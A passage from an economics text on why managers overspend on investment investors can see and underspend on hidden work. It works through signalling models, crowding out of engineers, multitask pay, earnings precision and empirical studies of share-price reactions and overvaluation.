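Investors must also be unable to check the project's productivity before they set the share price. If the company publishes a long-term contract for the data centre's whole capacity, investors can calculate the centre's income themselves and learn nothing new about θ from a larger building. An audit that comes out two years later doesn't help a manager whose shareholders are selling now. Information that isn't about the project can also help. Aghamolla and colleagues found that the companies most exposed to the fund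 scandal were less likely to cut research when they beat analysts' forecasts by more than three cents a share. A company whose earnings already look strong may not need a costly signal.

Managers overspend only if outsiders can also see the amount spent. In the model by Aghamolla and colleagues, investors see only earnings, so healthy companies signal their health by investing less.

Finally, a weak firm has to lose something by imitating a strong one. In the data centre example, this requires w to be below 1. If w were 1, a manager would care only about today's price and get the same payoff from a given investment whatever her θ, so the weak firm's manager could copy the strong firm without losing anything. As w approaches 1, the strong firm has to spend more and more to deter imitation. Its investment approaches four times the efficient amount, and the true value of its data centre approaches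 zero.

The spending must also be real. If a company could announce a large data centre, benefit from the higher share price and then quietly cancel the order, a weak firm could do the same. Investors would soon stop treating such announcements as evidence of strength.

### What should happen to the share price

If investors read visible spending as a sign of productivity, a company's share price should rise when the company reveals that it will spend more than they expected. In the example where w is 0.5 and the lowest θ is zero, investors price the data centre at one third of the amount invested, so they price it at 75 if the company invests 225 and at 108 if it invests 324.

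McConnell and Muscarella, in *Corporate capital expenditure decisions and the market value of the firm*, studied the share prices of 658 companies around the dates when they announced their capital spending plans. Industrial companies' shares did better than otherwise expected when the companies announced increases, and worse when they announced cuts. Public utilities' announcements had no significant effect. One possible reason is that regulators often limit what a utility can earn on its investments, so investors learn little about its profitability from a bigger plan.

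The result for industrial companies is evidence against one rival explanation of overspending, that managers mostly expand to build empires for themselves. If investors believed this, a company's share price should fall when it announces a larger budget. But the result does not show that these companies overspent. Even if managers had a w of zero and invested efficiently, those with better projects would invest more, so investors would still learn about θ from the announcement and the price would rise.

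The two cases differ in how far the price rises. In the example, the general formula is

price = investment × (1 − w)/(1 + w).

Each dollar of investment goes with a dollar of net market value when w is zero, but with only 33 cents when w is 0.5, because investors allow for the overbuilding. So if managers are overspending to impress investors, managers who care more about today's price should invest more at a given level of productivity, and the market should value each dollar they invest less highly. Researchers can observe the investment and the price, but they would find it much harder to hold productivity constant because, in the theory, outsiders cannot see it.

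## When visible spending takes resources from hidden work

Suppose the software company now runs both projects and has plenty of money. As before, amounts are in millions of dollars, θ and φ are both 10, and w is 0.5. The efficient plan is to spend 100 on each project. But the manager spends 225 on the data centre and 25 on reliability, so each project is worth 75 instead of 100.

The data centre does not take money from the reliability programme. One part of the manager's payoff depends only on the data centre and the other only on the reliability programme, so her best choice for either is the same whatever she does about the other. If the board cancelled the data centre, she would still spend 25 on reliability. The two mistakes occur together because both come from her concern for today's price.

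| Price weight (w) | Visible spending | Hidden spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 121 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 225 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 361 | 1 |

A researcher who compared four companies like these would find that those with bigger data centres spent less on reliability, even though none of them had moved money from one project to the other. To detect crowding out, she would need to find a case where visible spending rose for a reason unrelated to w, such as a local tax break for data centres, and check whether hidden spending fell.

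### Competing for the same engineers

Visible spending can crowd out hidden work only if the two projects are linked, most simply by a scarce input that both use. Suppose both need the same specialist engineers, and a unit is the amount of their time that normally costs $1 million. Many identical software companies hire from a pool of 200 units per company. That is just enough for the efficient plan, but each manager wants 225 + 25 = 250 units, so engineers' pay rises.

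If a unit costs p instead of 1, the manager's choices become

visible = 225/p² and hidden = 25/p².

The two amounts add up to 200 when p² is 1.25, so p is about 1.12. Engineers cost about 12% more, and each company uses 180 units on its data centre and 20 on reliability. The 200 units bring in about 358, compared with 400 under the efficient plan.

Reliability work is now 80 units below the efficient amount. If the managers built data centres of the efficient size, total demand would be 125, engineers would cost the usual amount, and reliability would get 25 units. So 75 of the 80 units are missing because investors cannot see the programme, and the other 5 because of crowding out.

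Crowding out looks minor partly because the managers have already cut reliability work so far that it hardly competes for engineers. The next table adds a case where investors can see the reliability work and know how productive it is, so managers want the efficient amount.

| What managers do | Price of a unit | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose efficiently for both projects | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
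| Cut reliability only | 1.00 | 100 | 25 |
| Overbuild the data centre only | 1.27 | 138 | 62 |
| Do both | 1.12 | 180 | 20 |

Starting from the last row, a reform that only stopped the overbuilding would restore 5 units of reliability work. A reform that only let investors see and value the work would restore 42. The other 33 units return only if both reforms happen. Crowding out therefore matters most at companies whose investors can already see and value reliability work, because those companies are still trying to hire for it.

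Short horizons at some companies can also hurt companies whose managers care only about the long run. If one of these long-run companies hires from the same pool, it pays the same 12% extra and chooses 80 units instead of 100 for each project, including its reliability programme.

The effect may fade as more people train as engineers. Once the pool holds 250 units per company, pay returns to normal and reliability work rises from 20 to 25, still well below 100.

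Money can be the scarce input if a company cannot borrow or sell shares. However, if investors know the total budget for the two projects, they can subtract the cost of the data centre to work out how much went to reliability, so that spending is no longer hidden. Bebchuk and Stole considered a manager who divides a fixed amount of capital between a short-term and a long-term project. As Dessaint and colleagues point out, she overinvests in the long-term project only when investors can see how she divided the money. The extra money comes out of the short-term project, but investors can see that spending too.

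### Attention and pay

A manager's attention is limited even when the company has enough money and staff. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. Its leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes fear that she will drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

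The employer pays a commission on the measured task, and the worker puts effort into it until a little more would cost her as much as it earns. She also does some of the unmeasured task for nothing, because people may enjoy work up to a point. Whether the commission harms the unmeasured task depends on how her efforts interact. Let s be the amount of unmeasured effort she drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If she doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best commission simplifies to

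commission = B₁ − s × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort is worth to the employer.

Suppose a unit of measured effort and a unit of unmeasured effort are each worth $10 to the employer. If s is zero, the tasks don't interact and the employer should pay the full $10, as in the ordinary theory of pay for a single task. If s is 0.5, each extra unit of measured effort costs the employer $5 of unmeasured work, so the best commission is $5. If s is 1, all the effort the commission attracts comes from the other task, and the best commission is zero. s can also be negative, because doing one task may make the other easier. At −0.5, the employer should pay $15, more than the measured work is worth by itself.

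This may explain why many contracts contain no bonus even for things that are easy to measure. If a builder can shift attention freely from careful work to fast work, any bonus for finishing on time will lead the builder to focus entirely on speed. When a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price and ask for a sensible balance between speed and care.

When the share price responds to the size of the data centre, the manager is in effect paid a commission on one of her tasks. If her hours are limited, she may spend them on building plans and contractors and not make decisions the reliability team needs, even if that team's budget is intact. The company could weaken this incentive by lowering w, though for the reasons Aghion and Stein give, it may want her to own shares she can sell. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest instead giving the tasks that are easy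 to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. This works only if the tasks can be separated, which is difficult when one is to do a piece of work quickly and the other is to do it well. Even separate teams may compete for the same engineers.

This kind of reason seems to explain why fast-food chains limit managers' incentives. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who lets her restaurant run down loses her own money, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus could leave that loss to the company. The difference in pay fits the theory, although the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much risk they are willing to bear.

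Investors' beliefs about what a manager is pursuing can strengthen her incentive to focus on it. In Aghion and Stein's model, a manager chooses between sales growth and profit margins, and investors give more weight to the one they think she is pursuing because they can learn more about her ability from it.

Suppose that half of this year's luck carries over to next year, that investors are as unsure about her ability as about luck in either measure, that w is 0.5, and that we can ignore interest. If the two strategies are about equally profitable, an unexpected dollar adds about 75 cents to the price when it comes from the measure investors think she is pursuing, and 50 cents when it comes from the other. Because investors expect her to pursue growth, she may stick with it until it brings in only about 90 cents for every dollar the same effort would earn through better margins. If they had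 expected her to work on margins, she would have stuck with those until growth was about 10% more profitable. So the same company, with the same opportunities, could neglect either task, depending on what investors expect.

### When the data centre helps

Visible investment can also make hidden work more productive. Suppose that as the software industry builds more data centres, toolmakers develop better ways to find faults, which raises φ at every company. No manager considers this benefit when she plans her own data centre, because one company has little effect on the toolmakers. If engineers are plentiful and φ rises from 10 to 12, each manager increases her reliability spending from 25 to 36.

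If there are only 200 units of engineers for each company, the better tools and the higher pay work against each other. Hidden work is then

hidden = (1 − w)²φ²/p².

It grows if φ rises by a larger percentage than the price of engineers.

| Productivity of hidden work (φ) | Price of a unit | Hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12 | 20 |
| 11 | 1.13 | 24 |
| 12 | 1.14 | 28 |

Without the overbuilding, φ would have stayed at 10 and reliability would have received 25 units. An increase in φ of about 13% offsets the crowding out, and a larger increase leaves the programme bigger than it would have been. So more spending on one project doesn't have to reduce work on another, even when the two compete for the same people.

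The manager would still leave much worthwhile work undone. When φ is 12 and engineers are plentiful, the efficient amount is 144. Her 36 is a quarter of that, just as 25 was a quarter of 100. Better tools increase the amount of hidden work but don't make it easier for investors to see.

The kind of help matters too. The manager responds to the better tools because part of her payoff depends on the company's long-run value. An engineer who receives a commission for measured work and nothing for results might not respond to them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the measured task has to make the unmeasured one easier for the person doing it. It isn't enough for the results of the two tasks to be worth more together.

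### When better earnings figures make things worse

Investors' information can also reduce hidden investment when no visible project competes with it. Some information about a company is hard, meaning that outsiders can check it, such as this quarter's earnings. Other information is soft, meaning that the company cannot easily prove it, such as how well trained its staff are or how loyal its customers are. Porsche refused to publish quarterly earnings, arguing that they encourage short-termism, and lost its place in a German share index in 2001 as a result.

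*The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2016) gives a reason to take that argument seriously. In its model, a company is equally likely to be good or weak, and only a good company has a worthwhile hidden investment. A good company's manager chooses what share of that investment to make. A weak company always has low earnings, while a good company's chance of low earnings is the square of the share invested, so it is 25% for half the investment and 100% for all of it.

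Investors learn a company's true earnings from its accounts with some probability, called the precision, and otherwise learn nothing from them. The shares then trade, and a speculator, such as a hedge fund, knows which companies are good. When a good company reports low earnings, the speculator's orders reveal its quality half the time. Otherwise, investors cannot tell the company from a weak one.

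Suppose w is 0.5, a good company's existing assets are worth $300 million more than a weak one's, and the full hidden investment would add another $100 million. If investors expect every good company to invest in full, they value a good company at $400 million more than a weak one. They also expect a good company to have low earnings, so they can't use low earnings to tell it from a weak one. Unless trading reveals the company's quality, they set a price halfway between the two values, which is $200 million too low for a good company. On average, low earnings therefore cost a good company $100 million in market value.

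Suppose the accounts are perfectly precise and the manager makes only half the investment. The chance of low earnings falls from 100% to 25%, which raises the expected price by $75 million. Long-run value falls by $50 million. She gives price and long-run value equal weight, so she prefers to cut the investment. If precision is only 50%, the same cut raises the expected price by $37.5 million, and she is better off investing in full.

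In general, she invests in full only if

precision ≤ 2 × (1 − w)/w × G/(G + D),

where G is the value that the full investment adds and D is the difference between the existing assets of good and weak companies. In the example the limit is 50%.

| Precision of reported earnings | Share of the hidden investment carried out |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | 100% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 100% | 33% |

Share prices are more accurate with perfect precision than with 50% precision, but each good company loses $67 million of long-run value. If a company could prove its long-run value directly, its share price would equal that value and the manager would invest in full. The harm therefore comes from improving one kind of information while the other stays poor, so the total amount investors know is a bad predictor of how much hidden work a company will do.

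Companies still have a good reason to publish precise earnings. A shareholder who suddenly needs cash may have to sell to someone better informed. Precise earnings reduce the expected loss from such a sale, so investors pay more for the shares when the company first raises money. In the model, the manager chooses either perfect precision or the highest precision that still allows full investment. In the example, she prefers 50% precision unless the shareholder might have to sell more than 80% of the company at once.

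She may be unable to keep to that choice. Once she knows that earnings are high, she wants to report them exactly. Investors realise this and treat a vague report as a sign of low earnings, so vagueness no longer protects her and she does only a third of the investment. Edmans and colleagues suggest that a legal limit on precision could help, such as a ban on publishing earnings at certain times. But the right limit differs from company to company. A limit that is too strict makes it more expensive for a company to raise money without increasing its investment, and one that is too loose still leaves hidden work undone.

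Hidden work falls here without any increase in visible investment, so this is not strictly crowding out. The model can also be read as describing a manager who divides a fixed total, which investors can see, between good projects that lower this year's earnings and poor projects that don't. When earnings are more precise, she shifts money to the poor projects, and investors see no change in total investment.

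Dessaint and colleagues found a similar shift in companies with several divisions. These companies gave relatively more capital to divisions in industries with long-term projects when analysts' long-term forecasts became more informative, or when their short-term forecasts became less informative. The researchers compared divisions of the same company in the same year, so a good or bad year for the whole company cannot explain the shift. But the evidence is about long-term and short-term projects, which is not quite the same distinction as hidden and visible ones.

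Outsiders also have limited attention. Analysts increasingly use data from outside company reports, and most of it seems to be informative about the near future. *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2024) found that when such data make short-term information easier to obtain, analysts' short-term forecasts become more informative and their long-term forecasts less so. Investors could therefore get better at predicting a company's next quarter but worse at judging a company whose hidden work will take ten years to produce results.

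## What weakens or reverses the overspending result

The software company's manager spends $225 million on a data centre when the efficient amount is $100 million, because investors see its size but have to guess its productivity. If investors had other information, or if the manager had to impress someone else, she might overspend by less or even underspend. In the data centre and reliability examples below, amounts are in millions of dollars, θ and φ are 10, and w is 0.5.

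### Investors learn what the project will earn

Suppose there is a chance, q, that investors learn θ before they set the price, perhaps because a large customer publishes its contract. If they do, the price equals the data centre's true value, and overbuilding only lowers it. Size works as a signal only when they don't learn θ, so the manager behaves as if her price weight were w(1 − q):

x = [1 + w(1 − q)]θ.

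| Chance that investors learn θ | Investment | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 225 | 75 |
| 50% | 156 | 94 |
| 80% | 121 | 99 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

A 50% chance that investors have the information removes three quarters of the waste, because the loss depends on the square of the price weight. Investors can therefore lack the information fairly often and most of the waste will still be removed.

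Investors already know φ for the reliability programme, and the manager still underspends on it, so they would need different information. If they had a 50% chance of seeing the income the programme will bring in, she would spend 56 instead of 25, and the programme's value would rise from 75 to 94. A reliable income figure helps with both projects because income depends on the amount spent as well as on productivity.

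Liang and Wen (2007) make a similar argument about accounting rules. Input-based accounts record what a company spent on an investment, while output-based accounts, such as those that use fair value, estimate what it is worth. Liang and Wen find that output-based accounts have a natural advantage in giving managers the right incentives because they are more comprehensive. But the estimate for a half-built data centre would probably come from its manager, who has as much reason to exaggerate its future income as to overbuild.

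### The accounts measure spending imprecisely

Even visible spending is rarely measured exactly. When a company puts up a building, for example, its accountants have to judge which set-up and interest costs belong to the building and which are ordinary expenses. Kanodia, Singh and Spero found that some such imprecision can make a company more valuable.

In the earlier example from their model, θ is 10 and half the income arrives after the sale, so γ is 1. The manager invests too much if buyers don't know θ, and too little if they can't measure the investment exactly. Liang gives a formula for the case where both are true.

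Let β (beta) be the share of the variation in reported investment that comes from real differences between companies, with measurement error causing the rest. When a company reports one more unit than expected, buyers believe only a fraction β of it. They use the same doubtful figure to judge how much the company invested and how productive the investment is, so β enters the formula twice:

investment = (1 + 2γβ²)θ.

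| Share of reported variation that is real (β) | Investment (efficient amount: 20) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30 |
| 90% | 26 |
| 71% | 20 |
| 50% | 15 |
| Close to 0% | 10 |

Measurement error gradually turns a visible investment into a hidden one. A little error reduces what the manager gains by overspending. If the error is large, the report hardly affects the price, and she underspends because she neglects income that arrives after the sale. The two effects cancel out when β² is one half, whatever the value of γ. The typical error is then about 64% as large as the typical real difference in investment. Kanodia, Singh and Spero conclude that accounts should be less precise when managers know more about profitability that investors can't see.

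Liang estimated how strongly American companies' investment responds to productivity and compared that estimate with the efficient response and with the response exact accounts would produce.

| Rise in investment per unit of productivity | Efficient | With actual accounts | With exact accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| Research and development | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

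Liang reports that imprecision reduces overinvestment by 28.6% for capital spending and 4.9% for research. These percentages are reductions in the whole response, which falls from 1.47 to 1.05 for capital spending and from 1.03 to 0.98 for research. Imprecision removes a larger share of the excess over the efficient response, about two thirds for capital spending and a tenth for research.

In this model, the share of an investment's net value that a company wastes is the square of the percentage by which its spending exceeds the efficient level. Capital spending is about 23% above that level, so companies waste about 5% of its net value. With exact accounts, they would waste about half. For research, they waste about 59% with actual accounts and would waste about 73% with exact ones.

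Liang also estimates that the best degree of imprecision would raise investors' welfare by 4.2% for capital spending and 22% for research. These figures are harder to interpret because they are based on the idea that buyers now pay more for companies than they would if companies invested efficiently. But buyers in the model pay exactly what they expect to receive, so a higher price isn't a loss to them.

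The research estimates are weaker than those for capital spending. Research figures were missing for 42% of Liang's full sample, and treating them as zero made the measurement error too large for the model to handle. Real research accounts are therefore probably less precise than the estimate implies, which would make overspending on research smaller. The model also implies almost no relationship between a company's investment and its earnings in the same year, but in the data the two tend to rise together.

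Precise figures can still help when companies invest too little. Kanodia and Sapra, in work described by Chicago Booth, argue that investment tends to improve when investors judge a company by its earnings and get worse when they judge it by its net cash flow. A likely reason is that cash flow combines investment with running costs, so a company that invests more appears to be doing worse. If so, separating the two more accurately would reduce underspending. Whether better measurement helps a company therefore depends on whether it already invests too little or too much.

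### The company commits to a fixed budget

Employees can also treat spending as a sign of a company's prospects. Almazan, Chen and Titman (2011), in *Firm Investment and Stakeholder Choices*, give the example of Shell, which agreed in February 2010 to put about $1.6 billion in cash and other assets into a Brazilian ethanol venture. Employees in Shell's biofuel division might have concluded that top management had good news about biofuels. They would then have had a reason to work harder, because their work was more likely to succeed.

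In the model, a firm's owner privately learns whether its prospects are strong or weak and then decides how much to invest. An employee receives half the revenue if the project succeeds, and her effort raises the chance of success more when prospects are strong. The owner of a weak firm wants her to believe it is strong, so that she works harder. The owner of a strong firm therefore has to invest so much that the owner of a weak one would not want to copy it. The argument doesn't involve a share price, so even an owner with a w of zero could overspend.

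The owner can avoid overspending by committing to a fixed budget before learning the firm's prospects. The employee then can't infer those prospects from the budget, so the owner has no reason to overspend. However, a weak firm will invest too much and a strong one too little.

Suppose effort is 20% more productive at a strong firm than at a weak one, and half of all firms are strong. Investment in the next table is scaled so that the efficient amount for a weak firm is 100.

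| Policy | Weak firm invests | Strong firm invests | Average value of a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee knows the firm's prospects | 100 | 144 | 76.8 |
| The owner chooses after learning them | 100 | 186 | 72.4 |
| The owner commits to a fixed budget | 121 | 121 | 73.2 |

Here the fixed budget is slightly better than free choice. If only a fifth of firms are strong, free choice is slightly better, at 59.0 against 58.5, because fewer firms overspend. If half the firms are strong and effort is 50% more productive at those firms, free choice is much better, at 148 against 122, because a budget meant for an average firm is then too small for the strong ones. Once the difference in productivity reaches about 84%, strong firms don't need to overspend, because their efficient investment is already too large for a weak firm to copy profitably.

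Almazan and colleagues find that when firms' prospects can take many levels, the best policy sets a minimum and a maximum for investment. The weakest firms all invest the minimum, and the strongest all invest the maximum. The minimum is more than the very weakest firm should invest, so even the best policy leaves some overspending.

An owner who learns that prospects are strong will want to exceed the budget, so someone else, such as a board of directors, may have to enforce it. Debt can also reduce her investment, because she pays the full cost of each extra unit but lenders receive part of the income.

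A high hurdle rate has a similar effect. Almazan and colleagues suggest this is one reason venture capitalists generally require expected returns of more than 25% on new investments. In Stein's model, by contrast, a hurdle rate of 27% was a symptom of a manager neglecting hidden work. A company with a high hurdle rate may therefore be underinvesting, or it may be trying not to overinvest.

### Cutting investment becomes the sign of strength

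A manager can also impress investors by spending less. In the model by Aghamolla and colleagues, the manager of a healthy company whose share price has fallen cuts investment to show that the damage won't last. Investors see only

reported earnings = earnings before investment − investment + luck.

The formula for the hidden project shows why the cut costs a healthy company less than a damaged one. If φ is 13, the efficient amount is 169, and cutting it by 25 reduces later income by 26, for a net loss of 1. If φ is 5, the efficient amount is 25, so the same cut ends the project and reduces later income by 50, for a net loss of 25.

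Healthy companies also tend to earn more before investment, so investors have good reason to treat high earnings as a sign of health. The strongest companies can therefore rely mostly on their ordinary earnings to show that they are healthy. Every company still cuts investment a little, including the weakest, because luck prevents investors from working out exactly how healthy each one is. In the data centre example, by contrast, the weakest firm invests the efficient amount.

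Cutting investment works as a signal of strength only if investors can't see the cut, so it would not work for the data centre. A strong company should therefore signal by spending more when investors can see how much it invests but not how productive the investment is, and by spending less when they see only total earnings and are unsure whether bad news will last.

Aghamolla and colleagues have some evidence that distinguishes this from Stein's version, in which investors learn nothing new from a cut. If Stein's version were the full explanation, cutting research should not improve investors' reaction to earnings, after allowing for how far earnings beat forecasts. They found that it did, but only at companies heavily exposed to the fund scandal. Companies that appeared healthy also spent less on research than the others for about two quarters, relative to their assets, and then caught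 up and overtook them. We would expect this if they had cut research temporarily to show investors they were healthy.

The test uses the research spending that companies report to identify cuts, but the theory assumes that investors do not see those cuts. Although the reported figure is incomplete, investors could have read it as easily as the researchers could.

The cut is not always wasteful, either. Aghamolla and colleagues measure the cut against what the manager would choose if investors knew how lasting the damage was. In their model, the investment's cost affects only today's price, and the income she actually produces affects only the later one. If w is below one half, she therefore gives more weight to income than to cost and would choose to invest more than is efficient. A cut might then bring her closer to the efficient amount.

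### Upside and downside risks

Visible investment can also be too high when the people choosing it have no private information to signal. *Imperfect Financial Markets and Investment Inefficiencies* (Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski, 2023) traces the problem to how shares trade. A company's owners choose an investment that everyone can see and then sell a fraction w of their shares. Some traders have imprecise private information about the company, while others buy for unrelated reasons. Each trader can buy only a limited number of shares.

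When demand is high, the price rises until only the more optimistic informed traders still want to buy. It settles at what the least optimistic of these buyers thinks the company is worth, which is more than the evidence as a whole supports. When demand is low, the price falls too far for the same reason. These errors cancel out on average if good and bad outcomes are symmetric. Otherwise, the average price is wrong, because extreme outcomes affect it as though they were more likely than they are.

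Suppose a project has a 5% chance of earning $1 billion and otherwise earns nothing, so it is worth $50 million on average. If shares are priced, on average, as though the chance were 6%, the project adds $60 million to the company's share value. A second project has a 95% chance of earning $100 million and a 5% chance of a disaster that loses $900 million. It is also worth $50 million on average, but if shares are priced as though the chance of disaster were 6%, it adds only $40 million. Owners who are about to sell their shares would prefer the first project, and would want the company to invest more in it than is efficient.

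Let m be the percentage by which the average price overvalues the return on investment, which is negative for a project with mostly downside risk. Then

investment ÷ efficient investment = (1 + wm)^(1/χ),

where χ (chi) measures how quickly the cost of an extra unit rises as the project grows. The next table uses a w of 0.5 and an m of 10% or −10%. It gives investment and true value as percentages of their efficient levels.

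| Rise in the cost of an extra unit when the project doubles in size | Upside risk: investment | Upside risk: value | Downside risk: investment | Downside risk: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 105 | 99.8 | 95 | 99.8 |
| 7% | 163 | 81 | 60 | 90 |
| 4% | 265 | 0 | 36 | 72 |

A small pricing error does little harm when expansion quickly becomes expensive, but it can make the owners waste the project's entire value when the company can grow at nearly constant cost. These results are for a single company. Albagli and colleagues find that if all companies behave this way, market-wide effects reduce overinvestment in upside risks but worsen underinvestment in downside risks.

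This account and the signalling account both predict overspending on a visible project with a small chance of enormous success. Their predictions differ for visible projects with mostly downside risk. Suppose a software company builds a facility to serve one customer for a fixed fee, and would owe heavy damages if the facility failed. If its owners unexpectedly need to sell more of their shares, so that w rises, the signalling account predicts a larger facility, while Albagli and colleagues' account predicts a smaller one. A researcher could look for this difference without knowing the efficient size, as long as the owners' need for cash had nothing to do with the facility's prospects.

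Later share returns offer another test of the two accounts. In the signalling account, investors allow for overbuilding and pay a fair price, so heavy investment should not predict poor returns. In Albagli and colleagues' account, buyers overpay for companies with upside risk, so when the share price also guides how much a company invests, higher investment should be followed by lower returns. They cite a 2009 study by Christopher Polk and Paola Sapienza that found this pattern. However, companies may also invest more when investors accept lower returns, so the pattern doesn't show which account is right.

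The two accounts also call for different remedies. Telling investors what the manager knows about productivity would stop the signalling, but the owners in Albagli and colleagues' model have no such private information to reveal. Albagli and colleagues instead propose taxing the project's income. With w at 0.5 and m at 10%, a tax of about 5% would bring one company's investment back to the efficient amount.

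| Assumption | Direction of the distortion |
|---|---|
| Investors see the amount but not the productivity | Too much investment |
| Investors may also learn the productivity | Less overinvestment, and none if they are certain to learn it |
| Investors see an imprecise figure for the amount and don't know the productivity | Less overinvestment, turning into underinvestment if the error is large |
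| The owner sets a fixed budget before learning the firm's prospects | Too much at weak firms, too little at strong ones |
| Investors see only total earnings and don't know whether bad news will last | Less than the manager would choose if investors knew, with smaller cuts where earnings are already high |
| Share prices exaggerate extreme outcomes | Too much investment in upside risks, too little in downside risks |

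## Evidence from ordinary firms

McConnell and Muscarella studied how share prices react to visible investment. They searched newspapers and the trade press from 1975 to 1981, found 658 announcements of capital budgets by 357 American listed companies, and sorted them into increases and decreases. They then compared each company's share return over the two days ending on the day the news appeared in print with its usual two-day return.

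When industrial companies announced an increase, their shares returned 1.21% on average, compared with the usual 0.19%. When they announced a cut, their shares lost 1.52%. More than a third of these announcements came out alongside other news, such as earnings, but the reactions were slightly larger when those announcements were excluded.

In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Jensen used this result to argue against the belief that the stock market is short-sighted. Investors who cared only about this year's profits would not welcome spending that pays off later. He thought managers, as distinct from the market, were sometimes short-sighted, for instance when they owned little stock and their pay rewarded accounting profit, or when they misunderstood what moves share prices.

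Stein replied that managers may invest too little even if investors are far-sighted. Suppose investors require a return of 10%, and a project costs $100 million and pays off once, a year later. A manager whose hurdle rate (the lowest return she will accept) is also 10% might announce a project that returns 12%, which adds about $2 million to the company's value. A manager with a hurdle rate of 27% announces only projects that add at least $15 million. Her announcements will please investors more, even though she has turned down many good projects.

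The share price would also rise if managers were overspending to impress investors, as it did for the larger data centre. We would therefore expect McConnell and Muscarella's result whether managers invest too little, too much or the right amount.

The size of the reaction doesn't settle the matter either. On average, the budgets changed by less than 1% of a company's market value, so market values moved by at least as much as the budgets. In the data centre example, an extra dollar of investment comes with at most a dollar of extra market value, and less if managers overspend. Investors probably learned about more than one year's projects, since a bigger budget may mean that more big budgets will follow or that the company's existing projects are earning more than expected.

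McConnell and Muscarella could not rule out the explanation based on existing earnings. They doubted it because public utilities' budgets should contain the same news about earnings, yet utilities' share prices hardly moved. But regulators limit what utilities can earn, which could make investors care less about that news.

### Signalling, empire building and over-optimism

Managers might overspend on visible projects because they like running a larger company, rather than to signal anything. Jensen's *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) is the usual source for this empire-building explanation. When a company has more cash than good projects, its managers may spend the extra on growth. Debt restrains them because they have to use some of the cash to pay lenders.

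Investors may also overrate a company's projects. A manager with a short horizon can then raise the share price by investing more, even in projects she knows are poor. In Albagli and colleagues' account, the effects are similar, but the overpricing comes from the way shares trade.

| Explanation | Share price when a company announces more visible spending | Share returns afterwards | Effect of a higher price weight (w) on visible spending |
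|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Rises | Normal | More spending |
| Empire building | Falls | Normal, if investors recognise the waste at once | Less spending |
| Over-optimistic investors | Rises | Poor | More spending at overpriced companies |

An empire builder spends less when w is higher because investors mark her company down for the waste, and she now minds more.

The rise in industrial companies' share prices is evidence against empire building as the usual explanation. But when companies announced bigger budgets mainly for exploration and development, mostly for oil and gas, their shares fell 0.55% on average. Signalling cannot explain this fall, because a manager who wanted a higher share price would have announced a smaller budget. Empire building can explain it, and McConnell and Muscarella thought it plausible that these companies were overinvesting, perhaps because of taxes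 and other government intervention.

The evidence for this exception is thin, though. It rests on 84 announcements, and investors might also take a bigger exploration budget as a sign that drilling costs more, or that the company's existing reserves are smaller, than they had thought. When companies announced increases that covered both exploration and ordinary plant, their shares rose by 2.27%.

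### Whether overvalued firms invest more

In *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment* (2009), Polk and Sapienza tested the over-optimism explanation on American listed companies from 1963 to 2000. The main test had about 31,700 yearly observations. They measured investment as the ratio of capital spending to a company's existing plant and equipment, and this ratio averaged 26%.

To find overvalued companies, they looked at discretionary accruals, the amount by which a company's profit not yet received as cash exceeds what is usual for that company. For example, a company can increase its accruals by recording sales before customers pay. Earlier studies had found that companies with high discretionary accruals tend to have poor share returns later, which suggests that investors had overvalued them.

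Companies invested more in years when these accruals were high. A typical rise in accruals went with about 2 percentage points more investment, for example 28% instead of a company's normal 26%. Polk and Sapienza compared each company with itself in other years and allowed for its cash flow and for how highly the market valued its assets.

The effect was still about 1.5 points among companies that had not issued shares that year, so selling shares at a good price and spending the money probably doesn't fully explain why overvalued companies invest more.

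The effect should be stronger where investors find a company hard to value and where shareholders plan to sell soon. Polk and Sapienza used heavy research spending as a sign of the first and frequent trading as a sign of the second.

| Companies | Rise in investment with a typical rise in accruals (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Below-median research spending | 1.5 |
| Above-median research spending | 3.0 |
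| Below-median share turnover | 1.2 |
| Above-median share turnover | 1.7 |

The difference between the research groups is probably real. The difference between the turnover groups is small compared with the margins of error and could be due to chance. Turnover is also a poor guide to shareholders' horizons, as Froot and colleagues' example of the two companies showed. So this part of the study is only weak evidence that short horizons increase visible spending.

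When one company invested at twice the rate of an otherwise similar company, its shares later returned about 1.2 percentage points a year less. The gap was about 2.3 points among companies with above-median research spending, and there was almost no gap among the others. The gap was also larger among companies with high turnover, and this difference is harder to attribute to chance than the one for research spending.

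These returns fit over-optimism better than signalling, which predicts normal returns. They could also fit empire building if investors are slow to notice the waste. Jensen expected managers with spare cash to build empires, and heavy investment did predict worse returns at companies with plenty of cash and little debt than at companies short of money.

Polk and Sapienza acknowledge that investors may have accepted lower returns from these companies, but see no natural reason why they would do so mostly for companies with high research spending and high turnover. *Fundamentals, Misvaluation, and Investment* used different tests, including one based on later returns, and also concluded that both real prospects and mistaken share prices affect investment.

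Ovtchinnikov and McConnell, in *Capital Market Imperfections and the Sensitivity of Investment to Stock Prices*, are more sceptical that mistaken share prices affect investment. They studied why some companies' investment follows their share prices more closely than others'. Debt, spare cash and the risk of financial distress helped to explain the differences, but measures of undervaluation did not. A company with heavy debts may be unable to invest until its prospects improve, and that improvement will also raise its share price, even if investors value the company correctly throughout.

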